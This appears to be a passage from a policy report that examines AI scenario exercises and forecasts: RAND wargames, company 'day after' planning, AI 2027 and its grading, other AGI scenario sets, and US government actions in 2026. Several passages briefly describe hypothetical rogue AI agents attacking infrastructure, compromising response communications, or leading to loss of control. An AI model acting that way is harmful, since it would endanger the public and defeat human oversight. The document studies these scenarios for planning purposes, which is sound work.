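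Threatcasting should produce a wider variety of crises than the Day After, because many groups write their own. It should also expose participants more to the explanation effect, since they invent the story, give it a sympathetic victim and then spend hours working out how it came about. The ten-year horizon suits armies, which take that long to buy equipment, but it is another problem when the subject is AI. A group that met in 2016 would have had to imagine the AI of 2026 from trends that predated modern language models.

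### Whom the exercises serve

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public and political revolt that could follow a catastrophe caused by AI. They thought the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months.

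The companies' planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would then move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect that Congress would lack the expertise to respond well, that a slowdown would hurt an economy that depends heavily on building data centers, and that nobody could recall the open-weight models already in circulation. Much of the planning is an effort to educate members of Congress. According to Curi, executives know that regulation can't pass now but want to influence the bills that politicians will turn to after a disaster. OpenAI said that it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable and uses them to prepare for various circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment.

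Five days later, Lawson (2026) replied in *The Day After 2* that American cyber policy has followed the same script for thirty years: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only in the aftermath, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is serious. Lawson calls such exercises a kind of fiction, "official" when governments produce them and "unofficial" when companies do. Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched, and argues that a company's exercise can work like marketing, by telling a chosen audience the story the company wants it to hear.

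Lawson doesn't object to contingency planning as such and accepts that scholars have made some wargames more systematic. The criticism fits the companies' exercises best. A company that plans for a disaster its own product might cause, and spends much of the effort briefing legislators, has an interest in what they conclude. Its scenario may still be right, because the companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do. But outsiders can't examine the exercises, so they can't tell how much of a scenario reflects that knowledge and how much is lobbying.

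RAND publishes its methods and at least describes its participants, so readers can check for bias. Robot Insurgency reports that 33 of its 50 participants were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and only 17 were current or former officials. RAND funded the work from its own income and from gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent supporters of research on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but a sponsor's interests would be most likely to affect the choice of scenario, and Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control of AI.

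Some of the findings are not what one would expect from the sponsors. In the nuclear study, many participants told the service that owned most of the bombers and missiles that a large nuclear arsenal no longer made the country safer. Players in Two Moonshots often recommended more capital and looser energy rules for AI companies, which would please the industry more than donors who worry about AI risk. Lawson's charge that exercises serve their sponsors is therefore a good reason to ask who paid and who attended, but it doesn't reliably predict what an exercise will conclude.

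A year before Lawson wrote, Smith and colleagues had in effect replied to the point about inevitability. They argue that AGI's effects could be so large, and their details are so uncertain, that the government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Policy will more likely develop through crises and specific incidents, so it makes sense to rehearse for them. This argument requires only that *some* crisis be likely, so a reader can accept it and still think that robots will never seize a factory.

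The reply is reasonable up to a point, but it closely resembles the part of the script in which Washington acts only after a catastrophe. It could also become self-fulfilling, because officials who expect to make policy in a crisis have less reason to make any beforehand, and an exercise without a Day Before lets them practice only the crisis itself. Governments can sometimes act without waiting for a catastrophe, as Washington did when it restricted the release of some models in 2026.

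### What a rehearsal can test

An exercise gives fairly good evidence of gaps in preparedness. If the people who would manage the response to a cyberattack don't know which systems to disconnect first, that gap exists today, even if an attack is unlikely. The evidence is weaker when most of the players are analysts standing in for officials, because someone at the responsible agency may already know. A phone call to the agency identified in the exercise would settle the question.

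Repeating an exercise helps to find gaps that most groups overlook. In Robot Insurgency, players in only one of the four runs pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they were relying on to organise a response. If each group has a 25 percent chance of raising such a point, four runs would all miss it 32 percent of the time, and ten runs 6 percent of the time. The four runs could therefore easily have missed other problems just as serious. The calculation assumes that the groups are independent, which is optimistic when they all get the same briefing and list of options.

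It's much harder to show that a government is ready. In a discussion, players can isolate a data center just by announcing it, so they wouldn't discover, for example, that the operator's night shift has no authority to do it. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players can trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure, to see whether either helps. With enough groups and random assignment, those runs would be a real experiment on how people respond, but engineers and live drills would still have to test whether the tools work.

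These exercises don't show how likely the crisis is. AI agents attacked Los Angeles in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because the attack was written into the scenario, so more runs would add no evidence about its likelihood. Even a two-sided game, in which the crisis might not occur, would mostly show what the players believe about their opponents. The scenario was set in late 2025 to early 2026, and that period has passed without such an attack. This doesn't count against the exercise, just as an attack wouldn't have counted in its favor.

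RAND could still use the exercises to study how they affect participants' judgement, and this would cost it very little. The four published sets comprise 46 sessions, or about 550 seats at a dozen players each, which is more people than most experiments on the explanation effect have had. RAND could ask every player for the probability of the crisis before the session and again a month later, and randomly assign some groups to a scenario of the same length in which the labs have an uneventful year. If players in both scenarios became more worried, they probably learned something about AI from the experts in the room. If only those who played the robot attack scenario did, officials should discount the alarm they feel when they leave.

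## Published AGI scenarios and the outcomes they choose

A published scenario can reach far more people than a two-hour exercise. In a 2026 post about the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox wrote that millions of people had read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. If imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, the small teams that choose these outcomes may have a good deal of influence over what officials expect.

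### Two scenarios from one organisation

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

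AI 2027 relies heavily on straight-line projections of computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. Past trends give the least support to the most dramatic part of the scenario, which starts in 2027. AI then speeds up AI research at a fictional American company called OpenBrain, so the scenario uses higher guesses for the trends. Over that year, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

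The "race" ending of AI 2027 was written first. The "slowdown" ending was added later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, came out in July 2026 and is mainly a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and inspect each other's data centers. The deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

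The authors want this outcome, but their own descriptions suggest that they did not work back from it. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, a podcast interview, Kokotajlo said that the scenario starts in the present, goes year by year, and assumes that the government follows the authors' recommendations. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, gives a similar account in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In his telling, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. He also says that the intelligence explosion starts in 2040 just for "narrative flow", and that he would give the AIs of that time until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure of safety.

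Plan A is therefore a forward scenario that answers a normative question. It fixes the American government's behavior and projects what would follow. It was presumably also written toward a particular outcome, since a co-author explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* launch post that the shorter scenarios for alternative plans end ambiguously "rather than driving to a specific concrete outcome".

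Parts of the plan also have deadlines like those in a backcast. According to Alexander, inspectors could find about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. If China hid the other 1.5 percent and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two governments therefore have to get what they want from the deal before then.

That deadline depends on how quickly algorithms improve. One commenter on the launch post argued that researchers would probably discover a far more efficient learning algorithm, which could make AI superhuman even on modest hardware. Inspecting giant data centers wouldn't help much in that case. Others replied that Plan A includes serious attempts to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress requires large amounts of computing power. The plan seems reasonably well protected against a gradual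 speed-up, since the governments could bring their deadlines forward, but a sudden algorithmic jump could make the deal useless before they had time to do so.

Kokotajlo may regret that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make a deal more likely. Writing year by year evidently didn't stop the authors from neglecting the years before the event they cared about most.

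Plan A will also be hard to grade. It presents the government's choices as recommendations and the effects of those choices as predictions. If Washington and Beijing never make the deal, nobody will be able to test the predictions about its effects.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

*AI 2027* is much easier to check, and the AI Futures Project has graded it twice. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

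| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead over other American labs | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench score rose 2.5 points from 72 percent, about a fifth of the 13-point rise the scenario predicted. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. With results this different, the average depends a lot on how the graders weight them. They averaged by category and got 58 to 66 percent. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, but seven of them were about computing power, and the graders didn't want one subject to count for so much.

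The time horizon shows how uncertain even a single grade can be. METR's 80 percent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the 2025 model in which AI progress matches the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

Most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 held up. AI agents appeared, struggled to gain widespread use and began to change programming. The graders admit that some of these predictions were easy. One was that labs would have written specifications for how their models should behave, which they already had when the scenario came out.

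In the newest grading, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimate that reality is moving at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. At 75 percent, a leading lab would have an "Automated Coder" in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

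The estimate of reality's pace rose from 65 percent to 70 or more, but the two gradings cover different predictions. In August the graders dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor SWE-bench result, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Some of the increase probably comes from that change. But the August grading may understate the current pace, because it came before METR's finding in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

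The biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey the authors chose showed no increase, though they suspect it was a bad measure. The plot also had a large error. In the scenario, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, and its leaders start to nationalise AI research, merge the best researchers into one group and direct most new chips to a single giant site. By August there was no sign of this. The authors were more accurate about China's technical position. They put the leading Chinese company about six months behind, and a comparison on Epoch AI's capability index gave about four months.

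The single speed figure doesn't capture a miss like this. The grading method is to write a detailed path, wait, check whether events are roughly on it, and then move the forecast earlier or later. If a country takes a different path, changing the dates won't correct the forecast. The method could therefore anchor the authors to their original plot even as they revise its timing. To their credit, they discuss the Chinese miss openly, and anyone can check their 2025 calculations in a public spreadsheet.

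Kokotajlo also compared the scenario's date with a simple trend projection based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these guesses, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

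Kokotajlo's fuller model gave similar dates whether it used uplift, revenue or time horizons, which he took as some reason for confidence. But the same person guessed the inputs in each case, and the update acknowledges that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose them. They tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen results from the simple model before choosing his uplift inputs.

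### Did writing forward keep the ending open?

*AI 2027* seems to have chosen the date of AGI in advance, though it may not have chosen between extinction and survival that way. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, a podcast interview, Alexander described the task as going from the present "up to 2027 when there's AGI", then to possible superintelligence in 2028. The story had to show what happened each month and make the result feel earned. This is close to the instructions for a backcast, except that *AI 2027* was written in chronological order.

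They chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder was 2030, while the timelines model behind the scenario gave December 2028. So at least one author helped write a scenario that moved faster than he expected, and writing it didn't persuade him of its dates. He has since said that his later date looks better than the model's.

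The two endings don't do much to counter anchoring on the date either, because the story splits only after AI has begun to transform AI research. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second plausible outcome removed most of the explanation effect. By that logic, reading both endings should make a reader less sure whether humanity loses control, but both include an intelligence explosion in 2027. A third branch in which progress slowed in 2026 would have helped counter the anchoring.

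Projecting forward by always choosing the most likely next step can also lead to an unlikely ending. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario was the team's best guess at each moment of the most likely continuation. Suppose there's a 60 percent chance that governments race and a 40 percent chance that they slow down. Racing leads to one of three equally likely endings, each with a 20 percent chance overall, while slowing down leads to a single ending with a 40 percent chance. A writer using this method would choose the race and then one of its three endings, even though the slowdown ending is twice as likely as any of them.

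The authors' timelines got longer during 2025 and shorter during 2026, and they explained the changes, which is some evidence that they are willing to revise their forecasts. They have changed their view of the outcome less. *AI 2040* describes the earlier scenario as a prediction that the race would end in extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. Perhaps this is simply what they think the evidence shows. But *AI 2027* gave readers two endings, and its authors now describe both as disastrous, including the one they wrote to be more hopeful.

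Writing the scenario forward made it easy to grade but did much less to keep its writers from starting with a conclusion, since they could already have an expected year in mind when they began.

### What other scenario sets assume

Most other teams that write about AGI for governments publish several futures at once. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a higher bar than doing most economically valuable work, and assumes that AGI is possible and transformative. Each future combines one of two patterns of development (centralised or spread among several actors) with one of four outcomes (development strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or halts). The futures have names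 such as "Cold War 2", "The AGI Coup" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

Pavel and colleagues chose outcomes for their large effects rather than their probability. They tested and revised these outcomes through 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and warn that the results may reflect any blind spots those experts share. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. Several of the outcomes are now familiar to anyone who follows AI policy, so people may make the opposite mistake and think them probable because they are familiar.

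*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out four scenarios based on what governments decide to do: an international halt, a US national project, light-touch regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. They discuss what each scenario would require and where it could lead, so a reader can look for missing steps, as in a backcast.

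*Advanced AI Possible Futures* comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Its team listed 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. That gave 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into what became five scenarios with two endings each. The choice of endings therefore depended much more on the team's judgement than on the combinatorics.

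*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or soon will. It then follows the choices facing the United States and China through four phases. These phases aren't full scenarios, but they serve the same purpose. The fifth set, *AI National Security Scenarios*, comes from a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held with the Canadian government in March 2025.

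| Set | Who built it | What came first | Outcomes | Is there a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues | RAND, with 26 interviews | A grid of outcomes, assuming AGI | The United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose power, or AGI development halts | No |
| Barnett and Scher | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Choices by governments | International halt, US national project, light-touch regulation, threats of sabotage | No |
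| CFG | CFG staff, with 20 outside experts | Nine yes-or-no conditions | Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off | Yes |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* | CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, with about 30 participants | Three uncertainties | A stall, advanced AI short of AGI, rival superintelligences, one dominant superintelligence, an uncontrollable one | Yes |
| CNAS | CNAS | The assumption that AGI is near or exists | Both countries pursue AGI, one is close, one has it, both have it | No |

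None of these teams derived its outcomes from a measured trend. CFG came closest to using trends, but it wrote its scenarios first and then chose growth rates to match. The largest training runs initially grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in the Plateau scenario and 3.5 a year in the Take-off scenario. These rates help readers compare the scenarios, but they aren't evidence for any of them.

Most of the teams also did not work backward in the strict sense. CFG wrote its scenarios forward, one year at a time, after deciding roughly what kind of world each would describe. Participants in the CIGI workshop received a background paper with draft scenarios before they arrived, so they began with outcomes that someone else had picked. A reader learns more about these works from when the team settled on the outcomes than from whether it worked forward or backward.

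### The outcomes that recur and the ones left out

Competition between the United States and China appears in all five sets. A single actor with overwhelming power, loss of control, and some kind of halt or treaty each appear in most of them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a pair of scenarios about who leads in AI, starts from the position that America and its allies must stay ahead. Anthropic sells AI, so that position also suits its business. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise started from a Chinese attempt to reach AGI first.

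The most obvious omission from Pavel and colleagues' scenarios is a plateau, in which the technology stops improving much by itself. Development does halt in two of their futures, but only because people or events stop it. In CFG's Plateau scenario, a big training run in 2027 yields too little to justify another. The CIGI report includes a stall in which AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026. It calls this unlikely, and adds that even AI frozen at its 2026 level would transform much of the economy as people learned to use it.

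After the acceleration of 2026, a plateau before AGI looks less likely than it did when most of these teams were writing. Omitting that outcome has done their readers little harm so far, but it could still make signposts harder to interpret. If every scenario in a set includes AGI, readers can't use the set to judge how often the same signposts would appear without AGI.

Teams also tend to leave out futures in which nothing goes badly wrong. CFG acknowledges that it dropped futures with powerful open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) but no large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because such futures were unlikely. That choice is defensible for contingency planning, but someone who reads all ten endings could easily conclude that open models nearly always lead to disaster.

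Anchoring could explain why the same outcomes keep appearing, because the teams know one another's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland were on CFG's panel of outside experts. So were Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote the CIGI report, and Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Both the CIGI report and Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027*, and CFG used its projections as an upper bound on training runs. If five teams each had an independent 50 percent chance of choosing a given outcome, all five would choose it only about 3 percent of the time. But if they all took it from one source, their agreement gives a planner no more evidence than that source alone.

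Shared evidence explains the pattern about equally well. The leading labs are in the United States and China, whose governments already distrust each other, and a few companies make the most advanced chips. Five teams that had never met would probably all write about a contest between the two countries. Four of the five sets also took shape mainly in 2024 and 2025, when the teams were reading the same news. CFG, for example, revised one ending after DeepSeek and other Chinese companies released competitive open models.

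Counting how often an outcome appears can't separate the two explanations, but checking whether scenarios keep using a popular outcome after the evidence turns against it could help. An all-out national push for AGI by China is a good test case. The *AI 2027* team said it had not happened by August 2026. That month, CNAS concluded that AGI was moving up Beijing's list of priorities but wasn't the central goal it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If scenarios written in 2027 still treat such a push as the normal case, without new evidence, anchoring will be the better explanation.

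Outside reviewers sometimes lead a team to reconsider its assumptions. CFG first assumed that an arms race over AI would end in acute conflict. After hearing from its experts, it added an ending in which the rivals avoid direct conflict and the world stays divided for a long time. But reviewers help less if they come from the same small group as the writers. Someone who studies procurement or the history of state-owned companies might suggest outcomes that an AI forecaster wouldn't.

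Starting from the assumption that AGI exists can also help planners find options they might otherwise miss. CNAS considers a phase in which China has AGI and the United States doesn't, and recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology. Few American officials would think of that while their own labs were ahead. CNAS also adds two qualifications that the titles of its phases don't convey. The phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it, and a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

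### Nationalisation and the events of 2026

A government takeover of AI is one of the few popular end states that can already be partly checked against events. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) lists that prediction as open, because national-security involvement is growing but no such project exists and the deadline hasn't passed. Barnett and Scher made a national project one of their four scenarios. In Zweibelson's story, the government uses emergency powers to take over an AGI company in 2027.

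The US government's actual response in 2026 was more piecemeal. In June, an executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

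The Pentagon was trying to get rid of Anthropic as a supplier. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. As the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer recounts in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a federal court in California ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. In September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one.

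Four days after that ruling, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

None of these events comes close to meeting the definition used earlier in the discussion of end states, which requires either majority ownership of a leading lab or continuing legal power over both what it trains and who may use its models.

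| Power over a lab | What Washington did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Owning it | No takeover of a leading lab |
| Deciding what it trains | No general legal power |
| Seeing models before release | Up to 30 days' access, officially voluntary |
| Taking models off the market | Used against Anthropic for 19 days |
| Excluding it from military supply | Used against Anthropic, with courts divided |
| Setting its safety procedures | Voluntary commitments with deadlines |

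In the nationalisation scenarios, the government treats the best models as a matter of national security and overrides a company's wishes. This important prediction was correct, and it came at a time when many people expected Washington to leave the industry alone. Anyone working back from a takeover would also have looked for old laws that officials could use in new ways, and export controls would have been a sensible candidate.

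But an end state that has either happened or not doesn't distinguish a government that does nothing from one that can pull a product from the market, since neither has reached it. A planner at a company that depends on Claude needed to prepare for 19 days without its best models. A backcast from full nationalisation could easily have treated that as a minor step towards nationalisation, though it may not lead to anything further. Officials discovered that they could remove a model without owning the company, which gives them less reason to buy or seize it.

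The supply-chain dispute fits the nationalisation story even less well. In that story, the government draws the most capable lab closer. In 2026, one part of the government pushed such a lab away while another decided when it could sell its products. Treating the government as a single actor simplifies the story but hides the disagreements between departments and courts that largely determined what happened.

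CFG's scenarios count nationalisation, investments of more than $10 billion and far-reaching partnerships with companies among the ways to meet a single condition about rivalry between the United States and China, so a large grant and the seizure of a lab could both count as "yes". CFG also ruled out an arms race unless AI could at least triple the speed of AI research, because it thought AI probably wouldn't become a national-security priority before then. But Washington was already treating AI as one in June 2026, and even in November METR estimated that AI had only about doubled the speed of research at Anthropic. There was still no arms race in CFG's sense, but its reason for ruling one out looks weak.

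Plan A almost completely avoids the subject of nationalization. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that the US government never simply takes over the companies in the scenario, although voters might like the idea and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, might provide the authority. The criticism is fair, since AI dominates a presidential election in Plan A.

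Analysts could fix much of this by writing end states for particular government powers. One might read, "By the end of 2029, the US government can keep any American model off the market for 90 days, and the courts have upheld this." Analysts could then work backward to the court cases, the technical staff who can judge a model in time, and the rules for customers who already depend on it, without having to decide whether the power amounts to nationalisation.

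### What trend projection could add

An analyst projecting from trends would not have predicted that the Commerce Department would use export controls on 12 June, because there were too few earlier interventions to form a trend. They could have projected when models would become good enough at hacking to alarm officials. That might have given a rough date for government action, but they would still have had to guess whether the action would be a seizure, a licence or a phone call.

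A forward scenario did only slightly better. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with the leading lab in late 2026. In fact, the Pentagon spent much of that year in a legal fight with one of the leading labs. Alexander credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable", one of Anthropic's models. He presumably means the June withdrawal. "Something like" could cover many different events, and Alexander helped write the scenario.

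Trend projection is more useful for estimating the value of a given control. In November 2026, the time horizon of the best models was doubling about every 110 days. At that rate, it would grow by 13 percent during a 19-day withdrawal, 21 percent during a 30-day review and 76 percent during a 90-day hold. If foreign labs kept improving at the same rate while an American model was held back, a planner could use these figures to judge how much of a lead the United States would lose under each control.
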